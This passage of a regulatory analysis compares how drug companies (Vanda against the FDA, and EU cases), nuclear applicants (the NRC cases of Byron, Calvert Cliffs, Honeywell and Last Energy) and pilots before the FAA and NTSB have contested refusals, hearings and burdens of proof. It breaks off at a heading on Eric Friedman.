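Garcia held first that the statute doesn't guarantee a hearing to everyone who asks. Vanda had relied on a sentence stating that a hearing "shall commence" within a set time if the applicant accepts the opportunity. He read it as a deadline for hearings that take place, and followed *Hynson*.

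The court also let the FDA require evidence about next-day impairment. Vanda complained that the agency had approved drugs for other sleep disorders without asking for equivalent evidence. The court thought the FDA had a reasonable explanation for the difference, because the agency had taken its definition of jet lag from the standard international manual of sleep disorders, which lists impaired daytime function as an essential feature.

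The FDA also did not have to consider approving the drug only for insomnia related to jet lag. It often accepts a narrower use, but Vanda asked for one only after the complete response letter, and the company could not name a case in which the agency had agreed so late.

Vanda's fourth argument, a constitutional one, was that the official who signed the refusal, the Principal Deputy Commissioner, had not been properly appointed to make such decisions. But Vanda had never raised this with the FDA, so it had lost the right to do so in court. Vanda said it could not have known who would sign, but Garcia called the company "a sophisticated repeat player" and pointed out that people other than the Commissioner regularly sign these decisions.

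Vanda won on the remaining argument, that its evidence raised a real dispute and so entitled it to a hearing. Its experts had given reasons and cited research, but the FDA had mostly dismissed their views as unsupported. Garcia conceded that many of the agency's statistical doubts might be valid, but the court only had to decide whether the FDA had shown that Vanda's experts could not be right.

The FDA faces a much harder test in court when it has refused a drug without a hearing, because strong evidence from the company is then enough to defeat it. In the ordinary substantial-evidence review of a refusal, the agency can win even if the company also has strong evidence. The FDA could have held a hearing on the same papers, preferred its own experts, refused the drug, and quite possibly won in court.

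Better drafting might not have helped the FDA either. Garcia wrote in a footnote that even if the drug centre's detailed reply to Platt counted as part of the final decision, there would still be "a battle of experts", the kind of dispute that needs a hearing.

Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) warned that companies could now use experts to manufacture disputes, and that an "avalanche" of challenges might follow. The firm has a point about the incentives, since an expert declaration costs far less than a clinical trial. But the experts must be specific, and a company that wins a hearing still needs the money and patience to go through with it. Most refused companies would rather fix the problem and resubmit.

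### Precise rules and general ones

Under Garcia's test, courts defer heavily to the FDA's decision to skip a hearing if the company has failed a precise requirement. If the requirement is general, the FDA has to show that the company's evidence is "conclusively deficient".

Suppose an FDA regulation required trials like Corran's to include at least 300 patients taking the blood thinner, and Corran had recruited 120. Anyone could confirm the shortfall from the file. An expert who swore that 120 was enough would be disputing the regulation itself, and the FDA doesn't have to hold hearings on questions of policy or law. But if the regulation only required an "adequate" number, Corran's expert could explain why 120 was adequate, and the FDA would have a factual dispute to resolve.

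The Supreme Court hinted at the distinction in a footnote to *Hynson*, noting that most of the FDA's rules for clinical trials were precise but some called for judgement. The D.C. Circuit turned it into a working rule over the next 15 years. In *SmithKline v. FDA* (1978), the court sympathised with the agency's "massive regulatory task" and deferred more readily where the standard was precise. *American Cyanamid v. FDA* (1979) was about a general standard. Experts for the company and the agency read the same clinical trials differently, and the court held that this was a real dispute, however reasonable the FDA's doubts were. Garcia took the phrase "conclusively deficient" from that case.

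In *John D. Copanos & Sons v. FDA* (1988), by contrast, the court upheld the FDA's decision to withdraw a manufacturer's approvals, without a hearing, because of conditions at its factory. The court reasoned that the FDA could do this even under a general standard if the company had "manifestly" failed to comply, and that "general and unsupported" statements from experts were not enough to prevent it. Combs, Roth and Platt had been careful to give the kind of detail that the experts in *Copanos* had left out.

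When the FDA refuses a drug for lack of evidence that it works, it can therefore usually avoid a hearing only by finding a precise defect. Most such refusals rest on the requirement for "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which is ordinarily a general standard, as neither side disputed in Vanda's case. In principle the agency could write more precise standards, such as a regulation requiring jet-lag trials to include a test of reaction time. But it would have to consult on them first, and it regulates drugs for far too many diseases to do this for each one. After *NicQuid*, the 2026 e-cigarette ruling, it also can't safely apply a fixed test that it has never put out for comment, at least in the Fifth Circuit.

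Pink Sheet's *Vanda Objects To FDA’s ‘Highly Prejudicial’ Hearing Process And ‘Extra-Regulatory’ Requirements* reported the company's complaint that the FDA had wrongly required it to disprove every alleged deficiency. The complaint was weak, though, because a company can lose without a hearing if it leaves even one fatal objection unanswered.

### A refusal that survived

The FDA won a similar case in 2020, *Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Research Services v. FDA*. The company wanted to sell oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, with a label presenting it as difficult to abuse. The FDA refused the drug without a hearing because it found that the company's studies didn't support the claim, so the label would have been misleading. The D.C. Circuit upheld both the refusal and the denial of a hearing.

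Garcia borrowed several rules from that ruling, including the "high level of deference" that judges give to the FDA's scientific analysis. The earlier court had also let the FDA ignore the oxycodone company's request for a narrower use because it came too late. But the oxycodone company hadn't shown that any disputed fact could change the outcome, whereas Vanda had filed detailed testimony on the question the FDA had called decisive. A company can't get a hearing by disagreeing with the FDA's policy, on opioids or anything else.

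Other companies whose drugs were refused have used the procedure less aggressively. Pink Sheet contrasted Vanda with two companies that also sought hearings, Intarcia, which had developed a diabetes implant, and Lexicon, which wanted to sell a diabetes pill to people with type 1 disease. Intarcia got a public meeting of outside advisers, who voted unanimously against the implant in 2023, and the FDA issued its final refusal in August 2024. A company with a weak case may well prefer to leave its request pending rather than risk losing at a public hearing.

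### A second refusal, then a hearing

Vanda's victory in August 2025 sent its jet-lag application back to the FDA, and for a while both sides tried to avoid the hearing. That October, they agreed on a framework for settling some of their disputes (Vanda Pharmaceuticals, 2025). The FDA would review the application again by January 7, 2026, and Vanda would ask for a pause in the proceedings.

The FDA refused again. By Vanda's account, reported in American Pharmaceutical Review's *Vanda Receives FDA Decision Letter Declining Current HETLIOZ sNDA*, the agency accepted that the trials showed some positive results but still found no substantial evidence that the drug treats jet lag. Its main objection, by the same account, was now to simulating jet lag in a laboratory. Fierce Pharma's *FDA answers Vanda's yearslong call for public hearing* quotes Vanda's description of the objection, which was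 that an early bedtime was not "sufficiently analogous to actual jet travel".

The FDA had already raised that objection in the 2024 refusal, and Garcia had noted in passing that Vanda's experts had answered it in detail, so that it too was a factual dispute. The agency could hardly rely on it to avoid a hearing a second time. On March 2 the Commissioner's office granted the request, which American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Hearing to Review Expanded Jet Lag Treatment Refusal* described as a rare step. In June the agency published the factual issues for the hearing in its notice, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Grant of Hearing Request* (2026), and called a preliminary conference for July 20. The presiding judge then set aside five days for the hearing, beginning December 14, 2026.

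Vanda still has to persuade the judge that its trials show better functioning the next day and not just better sleep, because the D.C. Circuit has upheld the FDA's definition of jet lag. If the judge agrees with Vanda, the drug centre can appeal to the Commissioner. If the Commissioner refuses the drug after a full hearing, a court will apply the ordinary test, which is much easier for the FDA to pass. But the hearing gives Vanda the chance to question the FDA's reviewers under oath and to make the agency choose between experts in public.

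Cheaper copies of Hetlioz have been on sale since early 2023, so approval for jet lag would probably be worth much less to Vanda now than when it applied.

### Thirty-one lawsuits

Jet lag is a small part of Vanda's dispute with the government. Karst (2024), a lawyer, counted 31 cases in about five years, including appeals, in *Vanda-lay Litigation Industries, Inc*, a post on a blog about FDA law.

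Most of the cases are about documents. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Vanda filed 18 suits under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records. It sought documents including the FDA's reviews of its jet-lag application and of another company's, and records of cases in which the FDA had waived a long animal study of the kind it was demanding from Vanda. The suits make strategic sense because a company that wants to argue that the regulator treated others more leniently has to get the proof into the administrative record before the decision, and the regulator holds most of that proof.

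Vanda reports that it has won nine of the 18 suits and that the FDA missed its legal deadline in the other nine. It may be defining a win generously, because Karst's table listed four of the suits simply as dismissed by October 2024. However, records cases often end in dismissal once the agency has handed over the papers.

Vanda also brought a separate lawsuit over the constitutional argument it had raised too late in its jet lag case. The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution reserves important government decisions for officials appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department. In August 2024, while the FDA was still considering tradipitant, Vanda's drug for the stomach disorder gastroparesis, the company sued to stop career officials from deciding the application. Law360's *Judge Says Vanda-FDA Appointments Fight Likely Ripe* reported that the judge thought he could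 hear the case but questioned whether it could succeed after a recent Supreme Court ruling. He dismissed it in July 2026. A win for Vanda would have threatened many other FDA decisions, because career officials sign a large share of the agency's approvals as well as its refusals.

The table lists the other main disputes, as Vanda described them in mid-2026, and adds two later or separate rulings. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Review of FDA Denial of Vanda Stomach Drug* (2025) covered the fast-track case, and Law360's *DC Circ. Revives Part Of Fight Over Braille-Free Drug Label* covered the Braille case.

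| What Vanda challenged | What happened |
|---|---|
| The FDA's refusal to give tradipitant "fast track" status, which speeds up reviews | The D.C. Circuit ruled for the FDA in December 2024, and the Supreme Court declined the case in November 2025 |
| Approval of a generic Hetlioz without Braille on its packaging, although many patients are blind | Vanda lost in February 2025, and the D.C. Circuit later revived part of the case |
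| Approval of another generic Hetlioz, over the studies comparing it with the original | Pending |
| The FDA's alleged disclosure of Vanda's trade secrets to generic manufacturers | The Court of Federal Claims let the claim proceed, then ruled against Vanda in January 2025; Vanda appealed |
| Refusal of Hetlioz for insomnia, without a hearing | The D.C. Circuit scheduled argument for September 23, 2026 |
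| Refusal of tradipitant for gastroparesis, without a hearing | Vanda petitioned the D.C. Circuit in March 2026 |
| A restriction on a year-long trial of tradipitant, over the missing animal study | Vanda sued in April 2026 |

Vanda has lost most of the claims that judges have decided, except those about delay, documents and hearings, in which it asked the FDA only to follow its own procedures. It has not persuaded any court that a drug works, and no court has ordered the FDA to approve one. The FDA has meanwhile approved two other Vanda products, tradipitant for motion sickness in December 2025 and a psychiatric drug early in 2026. These approvals don't settle whether the lawsuits made the FDA more or less willing to refuse.

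The insomnia and gastroparesis petitions matter most for other companies because they test how far Garcia's ruling reaches. The FDA announced the insomnia decision in March 2025, five months before the ruling, in its *Notice of the Denial of a Hearing Request* (2025). When the D.C. Circuit ruled, the agency had only proposed to deny a hearing on gastroparesis, but it went ahead with the denial anyway. It may be right that the evidence for these uses is conclusively deficient, which Garcia's ruling still allows as a reason to deny a hearing. If the court disagrees in either case, companies will have good reason to think that a detailed expert declaration is normally enough to get a hearing.

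### The FDA asks Congress to abolish the hearing

The FDA wants a more permanent solution. In April 2026 it attached 27 requests for new legislation to its annual budget. Karst (2026), in *FDA's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals*, printed the agency's text of one, which he called the "Anti-Vanda Proposal".

It would make three changes to the procedure for both new and generic drugs. Congress would replace the 180-day limit, which Vanda has used in several lawsuits, with a reference to the review times that the FDA negotiates with the industry. It would add complete response letters to the statute, which doesn't currently mention them. It would also replace hearings with "an appeal process" modelled on the one for withdrawing drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence. Under that process, a company gets a meeting, a written appeal to the Commissioner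 or a delegate and, in some cases, a public session with outside advisers, but it can't question witnesses before a judge.

There is a reasonable case for this. The FDA has managed for decades with almost no formal hearings, and few people think cross-examination is the best way to judge a clinical trial. An appeal to a senior official, with advice from independent scientists, would be faster and perhaps more accurate. The worry is that the same agency would then control every stage before the appeals court, which would see only the file the agency had assembled. A company in Vanda's position would have to hope that a judge applying the ordinary test, which is more forgiving to the agency, noticed that the FDA had not answered Platt.

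The FDA has also asked for explicit power to publish the safety and effectiveness problems it lists in complete response letters, arguing that other companies could learn to avoid the same mistakes. Publication would help the agency too, because when only the company talks about a letter, reporters and investors hear the company's version of why its application failed.

### Conflicts of interest in Europe

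In the European Union, a committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses a new drug and the European Commission makes the formal decision, nearly always following the committee's recommendation. If the committee recommends refusal, the company can ask it to re-examine the application under different lead reviewers and to consult a panel of outside specialists. If the Commission then refuses the drug, the company can challenge the decision in the General Court.

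EU courts won't reassess the science unless the error is manifest, so a company has a better chance if it can find fault with the procedure. EU law requires public bodies to be impartial, and to appear so. A company that challenges an expert has to show that an outsider could legitimately doubt his impartiality and that the agency hadn't done enough to remove the doubt, but it doesn't have to prove that he was biased.

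D&A Pharma, a French company, won on this basis over Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. After the EMA's committee recommended refusal, the company asked it to consult the agency's standing group of psychiatric experts. The committee instead set up a special panel, which included a lead investigator for a rival product. The Commission refused Hopveus in July 2020. The General Court dismissed D&A Pharma's challenge in 2022, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It held that the committee should have consulted the standing group, and that the rival investigator's presence cast legitimate doubt on the panel's impartiality. The ruling entitled D&A Pharma to a new examination of Hopveus but did not give it permission to sell the drug.

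The Spanish company Pharma Mar had a more complicated fight over Aplidin, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The EMA's committee thought the benefit too small, because patients in the main trial went only about a month longer before their disease got worse. The Commission refused the drug in 2018. Two years later the General Court annulled the refusal, partly because experts on the advisory panel worked for a university hospital, which the judges treated as a pharmaceutical company.

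Germany and Estonia appealed the General Court's ruling on Aplidin, which governments don't often do in a dispute over a company's drug. If working at a university hospital counted as working for the drug industry, the EMA would have struggled to find cancer specialists to advise it. In June 2023 the Court of Justice agreed that the General Court had misread the agency's rules on conflicts of interest and sent the case back. The *Hopveus* judgment came out before the General Court could decide again, and in 2024 the Commission withdrew its refusal of Aplidin and returned the application to the EMA.

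Neither company needed to show that the regulator had been wrong about its medicine. Aplidin's refusal was undone after six years, although the trial results had not changed since 2018. The EMA can prevent some of these challenges with little effort by checking its experts for conflicts of interest before a panel meets. It can't prevent all of them, because the people who know most about a new treatment have often worked on a competing one. A panel that excludes everyone with such ties may be easier to defend in court but worse at judging the drug.

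## How have nuclear applicants fought refusals?

Nuclear applicants have mostly fought refusals inside the regulator. The kind of hearing that Vanda spent years requesting from the FDA is a routine part of American nuclear licensing, so an applicant can dispute a refusal before judges without suing. Few have had to, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) very rarely refuses a reactor outright. One of its boards refused the Byron plant in Illinois in 1984, then authorised it nine months later. A refused company has beaten the NRC in court at least once, over money rather than reactor safety. More recently, several start-ups sued to escape the licensing system altogether.

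### How the NRC decides a contested licence

An applicant first has to satisfy the NRC's staff, mostly engineers, who question it at length and then write a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, also reports on the application. The NRC relied on both documents when it ruled in 2026 on a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming.

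Residents, campaign groups and states can object. A licensing board hears objections that are specific enough, which the NRC calls contentions. The three board members are usually a mix of lawyers and scientists. The NRC employs them, but they don't answer to the staff who reviewed the application. Witnesses testify under oath, and the staff take part as one of the parties, often on the applicant's side. For example, one board scheduled arguments for February 2026 on a local environmental group's challenge to four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, according to Nuclear News' *NRC board to hear challenges to Dow's Long Mott application* (2026).

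The applicant has the burden of proof throughout. An objector must first put an issue in dispute, and the applicant must then prove its side. If the staff refuse an application, the applicant can ask for a hearing, where it still has the burden.

In 1984 the losing side could take a board's decision to an appeal board, and could then ask the five commissioners who run the NRC to review the case. The NRC abolished the appeal boards in 1991, so appeals now go straight to the commissioners. A party must appeal to the commissioners before going to a federal appeals court.

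The applicant is always a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding, but its opponents may not be. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that Texas and a landowning company could not challenge a licence for a nuclear waste store because they had not been parties to the proceeding, and the Fifth Circuit then dismissed their case (Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Tosses Texas Nuclear Storage Suit per High Court* (2025)).

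### Byron: how the board came to refuse

Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago electricity company, applied in 1978 to operate two reactors it was building near Rockford, Illinois. The local League of Women Voters and two other groups objected. The League mainly argued that the company was unable or unwilling to maintain proper quality assurance, the checks a builder uses to confirm that safety-related work meets the required standard.

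The League nearly lost the chance to argue this in 1981, when the licensing board dismissed it from the case for failing to answer the other side's written questions. An appeal board reinstated it but told the licensing board to limit the number of the League's contentions. Commonwealth Edison (1984) wrote in its appeal brief that the contention on quality assurance "survived the cut".

In early 1982 a team of NRC inspectors examined the half-built plant. They found no serious construction defects, but found that contractors had poorly assessed and certified their own inspectors. Those inspectors had been approving wiring, pipes and welds for years, and nobody could be sure they would have spotted a bad weld. The company began rechecking a sample of the inspectors' work.

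The board did not consider this finding during its first hearings on quality assurance, which ended in April 1983. Two weeks later the League produced a new witness, John Hughes, a former inspector for the electrical contractor, Hatfield Electric. The board reopened the hearing to find out, among other things, whether Hatfield had given its inspectors the answers before they retook tests they had failed. In August it questioned NRC investigators in private about workers' allegations, although both the company and its opponents objected to being shut out.

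On January 13, 1984, the board refused the licence. Commonwealth Edison had won on seven of the eight issues but had not proved its case on quality assurance. The board was most worried about Hatfield, with its "long and bad quality assurance history", and Hunter, the piping contractor. Unlike the other weak contractors, neither was having all of its work reinspected.

The NRC's staff had testified that the plant could operate safely and had recommended a licence. The League's lawyers later conceded that the evidence contained no uncorrected defect that might have mattered for safety. If the NRC had carried the burden of proof, as OSHA did in the benzene case, it would have had no grounds for refusing.

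### What was wrong with the refusal

The Byron board knew that the final results of the recheck were almost ready, and it could have told the parties its doubts and waited. It refused partly because it thought a refusal would be "least harsh" to the company, which could appeal against a final decision at once. Without one, the company could have faced the same problem as Nostrum, the generic drug maker, which lost its lawsuit because the FDA's letter was not a final decision.

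Commonwealth Edison appealed, arguing that the licensing board had ignored the appeal board's recent standard for judging quality assurance, had mistaken the staff's caution about the recheck for disapproval, and had apparently relied on what the investigators told it in private. It also complained that the licensing board had refused the licence over concerns it had never expressed, when it could have asked for more evidence. The company asked the appeal board to authorise the licence immediately or, failing that, to reopen the case before different judges. The staff agreed that the refusal was a mistake but thought the evidence did not yet justify a licence.

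The appeal board's May 7 decision, published in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances*, was close to the staff's position. It held that the licensing board had to withhold the licence while "legitimate uncertainty" remained about whether the company had built the plant properly. But the licensing board could refuse the application outright only if it found that the company could neither cure its failings nor overcome them with other evidence. It had made no such finding, and had even remarked that the company was "catching up". The appeal board sent the case back to the same judges to hear evidence on the completed recheck.

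### Rechecking the inspectors

Commonwealth Edison had properly certified inspectors recheck the work that a sample of the original inspectors had approved in their first 90 days. An original inspector passed if the new one agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions, and 90% on subjective ones, which in practice meant judging welds by eye. If he failed, the company checked his next 90 days. If he failed again, it checked all his remaining work of that type and enlarged the sample of inspectors by half.

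*Review of ALAB-793* (Fitzgerald, 1985), an NRC lawyer's memo to the commissioners, includes the appeal board's final decision, which gives the results for Hatfield, Hunter and Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory, a contractor the licensing board had added to the inquiry. Every inspector passed on objective items. On welds, one inspector from Hatfield, one from Hunter and three from Pittsburgh Testing failed the first round. Four of the five had done no later inspections, so the company tested substitutes, who passed. The fifth failed again, and the company rechecked the rest of his accessible work and every other Pittsburgh Testing inspector who had done accessible weld inspections, who all passed.

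Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had designed the plant, assessed the discrepancies and concluded that none of them affected safety. The company repaired some and left the rest. A critic could fairly object that the firm was assessing its own work, and one of the League's witnesses made a similar point.

In September 1984 the NRC (1984) filed its staff's draft of a new decision. According to the draft, inspectors doing the recheck could repeat only about 80% of Hatfield's inspections, 70% of Hunter's and well under half of Pittsburgh Testing's, because soil cannot be inspected again once there is a building on it.

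Two NRC officials also doubted that the recheck had tested what it was meant to test. D. W. Hayes wrote in a memo that it "tells us little about the capability and effectiveness of the selected inspectors", although he later said he meant only that it was not conclusive. William Forney, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at Byron, thought the good results might as easily be due to good construction as to good inspectors, though he called his disagreement with his colleagues minuscule.

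Forney had a point. The company rechecked only work the original inspectors had accepted. If 97% of items were sound, an inspector who approved everything without looking would have agreed with the second inspector 97% of the time and passed. So the recheck was a weak test of the inspectors, though a better one of the plant, at least for the parts anyone could still reach. The League wanted the company to prove that the plant was sound. The appeal board replied that the League had misread the board's instructions, which were to find out whether the inspectors were competent.

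On October 16, 1984, the licensing board found the inspectors competent and the work adequate, reversed its earlier refusal and authorised the licence. The appeal board upheld this on December 20. According to Fitzgerald's memo, nobody asked the commissioners to review the decision, so the dispute never reached a court. Byron's first reactor began commercial operation in 1985.

### Did the refusal work?

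The company got its licence for Byron only after proving what it had failed to prove in January, but the refusal did not cause the recheck. The NRC's inspectors had prompted it in 1982, and the company had nearly finished it when the board ruled. Without the refusal, the staff would probably have reviewed the final results themselves and issued the licence.

The case did force the company to defend the results in public. The League could question the engineers, the board could add a contractor, and two sceptical NRC officials had to explain themselves under oath. The appeal board would have given the League all of this without a refusal, since it thought the licensing board should have withheld the licence and held a further hearing. The burden of proof mattered more than the formal refusal, which added little except a quicker appeal.

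The whole dispute took about eleven months, and the company won with new evidence that a court would normally have refused to consider.

### Calvert Cliffs and the Louisiana plant

UniStar Nuclear wanted to build a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. UniStar began as a joint venture between an American company, Constellation Energy, and Électricité de France (EDF), which the French government mostly owned. Constellation sold its share to EDF in 2010. The Atomic Energy Act, the main American nuclear statute, barred the NRC from licensing a reactor under foreign ownership, control or domination, and the project's opponents raised this before a licensing board.

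In August 2012 the board found UniStar ineligible and gave it 60 days to find an American partner. UniStar didn't find one, and in March 2013 the commissioners left the ruling in place. More safety evidence or a better-argued application would not have changed the outcome. UniStar did not take the NRC to court, and withdrew its application in 2015. In 2024 Congress relaxed the ban on foreign ownership for companies from most allied countries, so an applicant in UniStar's position might now succeed.

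The trade site Utility Dive reported that the NRC had never before upheld the refusal of a licence for a commercial reactor, and that the only previous refusal, for a plant in Louisiana, had been reversed. The first claim may well be right, but the second is wrong because it leaves out the refusal for Byron.

The Louisiana plant was almost certainly the Claiborne Enrichment Center, a uranium enrichment plant that a consortium called Louisiana Energy Services wanted to build between two small, mostly Black communities. In 1997 a licensing board refused to authorise the licence. It held that the regulator's staff had not properly investigated whether race had influenced the choice of site, or how closing the road between the two communities would affect residents. In 1998 the commissioners reversed only the first finding, upheld the second and ordered more study. The consortium withdrew within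 weeks, so the Louisiana plant never got a licence, and it later built its plant in New Mexico.

### Honeywell's day in court

Honeywell owned a plant in Metropolis, Illinois, that converted uranium into a form suitable for enrichment. The NRC requires the owners of such plants to show that they can pay to clean them up. A wealthy enough company can guarantee the money itself, but the NRC counts only tangible assets when it applies this test. Much of Honeywell's value on paper was goodwill, the premium it had paid when buying other businesses, so it needed an exemption. The NRC had granted one in earlier years but refused in 2009.

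Honeywell sued, and in *Honeywell International v. NRC* (2010) the D.C. Circuit set the refusal aside because the NRC had not adequately explained why it was now treating the company differently. The e-cigarette makers relied on the same rule, that an agency must acknowledge and justify a change of position. As usual, the win led to a second decision, but Honeywell does not seem to have gained much from it. The staff refused the exemption again, with fuller reasons, and the commissioners upheld that decision in 2013.

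The Honeywell case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a reactor refused on safety grounds. The judges only had to compare how the NRC had treated the company in different years, and did not have to question any engineering judgments.

### A lawsuit against the licence itself

In December 2024 Texas, Utah and Last Energy, a company developing very small reactors, sued the NRC in a federal court in Texas. The NRC had not refused Last Energy a licence, and the plaintiffs argued that the company should not need one. By the time of the State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Louisiana, Florida, the Arizona legislature and two more start-ups, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, had joined. Deep Fission plans to put reactors a mile underground.

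The plaintiffs challenged the NRC's definition of "utilization facility", the statute's term for equipment that needs an NRC licence. In 1946 Congress defined the term to include any equipment capable of using nuclear fuel. In 1954 it narrowed the definition to equipment that the agency determines "by rule" can use enough fuel to matter to national security, or can use it in a way that affects public health and safety. Two years later the agency issued a rule covering practically every reactor, without explaining why. The plaintiffs pointed out that the rule covers a research reactor at Texas A&M University that produces 5 watts, barely enough for a small LED bulb. They asked the court to strike the rule down, order a new one and declare that the companies' designs fell outside the licensing system.

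This was a better target for a lawsuit than a refusal, because *Loper Bright* had ended judges' deference to agencies on what a statute means. The plaintiffs also had a good point about the missing explanation. But the statute expressly leaves it to the agency to decide by rule what counts, and courts still respect that sort of discretion. Most of the evidence that the reactors could not harm anyone also came from the companies themselves. Last Energy, for instance, claimed that its sealed steel container left "no credible mode of radioactive release", which is the kind of claim a licensing review is meant to test.

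The NRC argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late and in the wrong court. It at first called the case frivolous, but in June 2025 it joined the plaintiffs in asking the judge to pause the case for settlement talks. According to Politico (2025), a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had told people at the NRC that he thought brokering a settlement was part of his job.

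The parties settled on December 1, 2026, and agreed to dismiss the case permanently. *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of Deep Fission's filing to investors, describes modest terms. The NRC admitted nothing, but it sent Deep Fission a letter promising to work in good faith on a route to a licence. The letter does not guarantee a licence or a date, and no court can enforce its promise. The 1956 rule remains in force for now. The companies can still challenge the NRC's future actions, including new reactor rules it is still writing.

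The plaintiffs formally got very little, and the states did not win oversight of small reactors, which E&E News' *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* had described as a possible outcome. But by then the companies needed the lawsuit less. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought might be the most consequential in a generation. Last Energy had also found a way to build without an NRC licence, through the Department of Energy. In October the department approved the safety analysis for the company's pilot reactor in Texas, leaving a readiness review as the last step before it could authorise operation (World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026)).

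It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed to any of this, because the administration wanted faster reactor approvals and would probably have pushed the NRC to change its rules even if nobody had sued. In January 2026, Last Energy and the State of Florida also petitioned the NRC itself to rule that the company's design needed no licence (*Petition for Declaratory Order*, 2026).

### Why so few refusals reach a court

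In the Byron case, the appeal board reasoned that a licensing board with doubts should normally withhold the licence and let the applicant produce more evidence, unless the problem can't be fixed. The applicant then has no final refusal to take to court, and usually has a cheaper way to get the licence.

Companies with weak applications often give up or start again. Oklo, another reactor start-up, is one of the few developers to have been refused. In January 2022 the NRC's staff turned down its application because it did not include enough information about possible accidents and the reactor's safety systems. Oklo could have asked for a hearing, but it went back to discussing a new application with the staff. In the same month as the Byron refusal, the owners of the nearly finished Zimmer plant in Ohio decided to convert it to burn coal. The NRC had halted most safety-related construction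 there in 1982 over quality assurance, and it never had to decide whether to refuse the plant an operating licence. Because of cases like these, counting refusals can be a misleading way to judge a regulator.

The NRC can also approve a plant with conditions. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it had to decide whether the site's undamaged reactor could restart. In 1981 its staff discovered that operators had cheated on their licensing exams, some of which were unsupervised. Two shift supervisors had cheated extensively. The licensing board could have recommended against a restart, but it imposed conditions that included two years of independent audits of operator training, surprise inspections of classes and tests, and routine checks of exam answers for signs of cheating. The appeal board wanted more evidence about the company's management and training. The reactor restarted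 in 1985.

A nuclear company also has to deal with the NRC for decades after it gets a licence. The agency will inspect its plant, approve its modifications and decide whether to extend its licence, so a company has to be very confident or very desperate before it accuses the staff of acting irrationally. Last Energy and its allies, by contrast, had no commercial reactors in operation for the NRC to inspect, and several state governments supported them.

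## How have refusals been fought in aviation?

American pilots can appeal to a tribunal outside the regulator, which drug companies and nuclear applicants can't do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues and revokes pilots' certificates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, hears the appeals and can overrule the FAA on the facts. But it decides only whether a pilot meets the written rules. A pilot who needs an exception to them has to go to court, where judges review the FAA's reasons. Eric Friedman, an airline captain with diabetes, spent more than two years in court without winning a certificate. Aircraft manufacturers could best afford to sue, but they seem to rarely sue over a refused design.

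### Appealing to the NTSB

An airline pilot needs a pilot certificate and a first-class medical certificate. If the FAA refuses to issue either one because the pilot doesn't meet its requirements, the pilot can ask the NTSB for a hearing. An administrative law judge, an official who runs hearings inside an agency, hears the witnesses and decides the facts. The losing side can appeal to the NTSB's five members, whom the president appoints. They are typically not lawyers and rely on their legal staff to write decisions, according to Alan Armstrong Law's *Pilots' Bill of Rights Passes Senate*. After that, the pilot can go to court.

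Airlines and repair stations can use the same procedure if the FAA suspends or revokes their certificates. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 49, §44709*, the FAA's findings do not bind the Board, which can reverse a revocation or convert it to a fine.

A pilot challenging a refusal has the burden of proof, but in a revocation case the FAA has it. In July 2021, a judge found that the FAA had proved a pilot broke its rule against false statements on medical applications, and ordered all of the pilot's certificates revoked. The pilot appealed to the full NTSB, which reviewed the case.

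The FAA can also appeal a loss in court if it decides that the NTSB's order will seriously hamper its work. But judges must accept the NTSB's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, according to FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 44709*. In drug cases that rule protects the regulator's findings, but here it protects the NTSB's, so if the FAA loses on the evidence before the NTSB, it will probably lose again in court.

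An appeal normally suspends a revocation, so the pilot can keep flying until the Board decides. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. The pilot then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review the emergency finding, and the Board has five days to act on the request and 60 days to finish the appeal. Before Congress rewrote the provision in 2000, the FAA could keep an order in force just by telling the Board that there was an emergency, according to the notes to the U.S. Code (2009).

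### What Congress changed in 2012

In 2010, Senator Jim Inhofe of Oklahoma landed a plane on a closed runway in Texas while people were working on it. The FAA made him take remedial training. The experience convinced him that pilots had too few rights against the agency, and he sponsored the *Pilot's Bill of Rights* (2012).

The main complaint was that the NTSB deferred too much to the FAA. General Aviation News (2012) wrote that the Board too often "rubber stamps" the FAA's decisions. Under the old statute, the Board could disagree with the FAA about the facts but had to accept the agency's interpretation of its own rules unless that was arbitrary or unlawful. A pilot could therefore prove his account of the facts and still lose because the FAA read the rule more strictly than he did. In revocation cases, the Board also had to follow the FAA's published guidance on penalties. Congress deleted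 both requirements.

The Act also told the NTSB to follow the federal courts' rules of evidence as far as practicable. NTSB judges had previously admitted third parties' statements more freely, according to DOM Magazine's *The Pilot's Bill of Rights*. The FAA now normally has to tell pilots that they are under investigation and needn't reply, and to give them the air traffic recordings and radar data they need for their defence.

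A pilot who loses at the NTSB can now take the case to a federal trial court instead of an appeals court, and the trial court must give it "full independent review". The original bill, the U.S. Congress' *S. 1335* (2011), would have let pilots skip the NTSB. An emergency order stays in force while the trial court considers it.

The change to deference was probably smaller than pilots hoped. Congress put the NTSB back under ordinary administrative law, which already favoured the FAA. In *Martin v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1991), the Supreme Court had held that when a regulator and a separate tribunal both read an unclear regulation reasonably, courts should follow the regulator's reading, because the regulator writes the rules and sees more of the problems.

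### Eric Friedman and the glucose monitor

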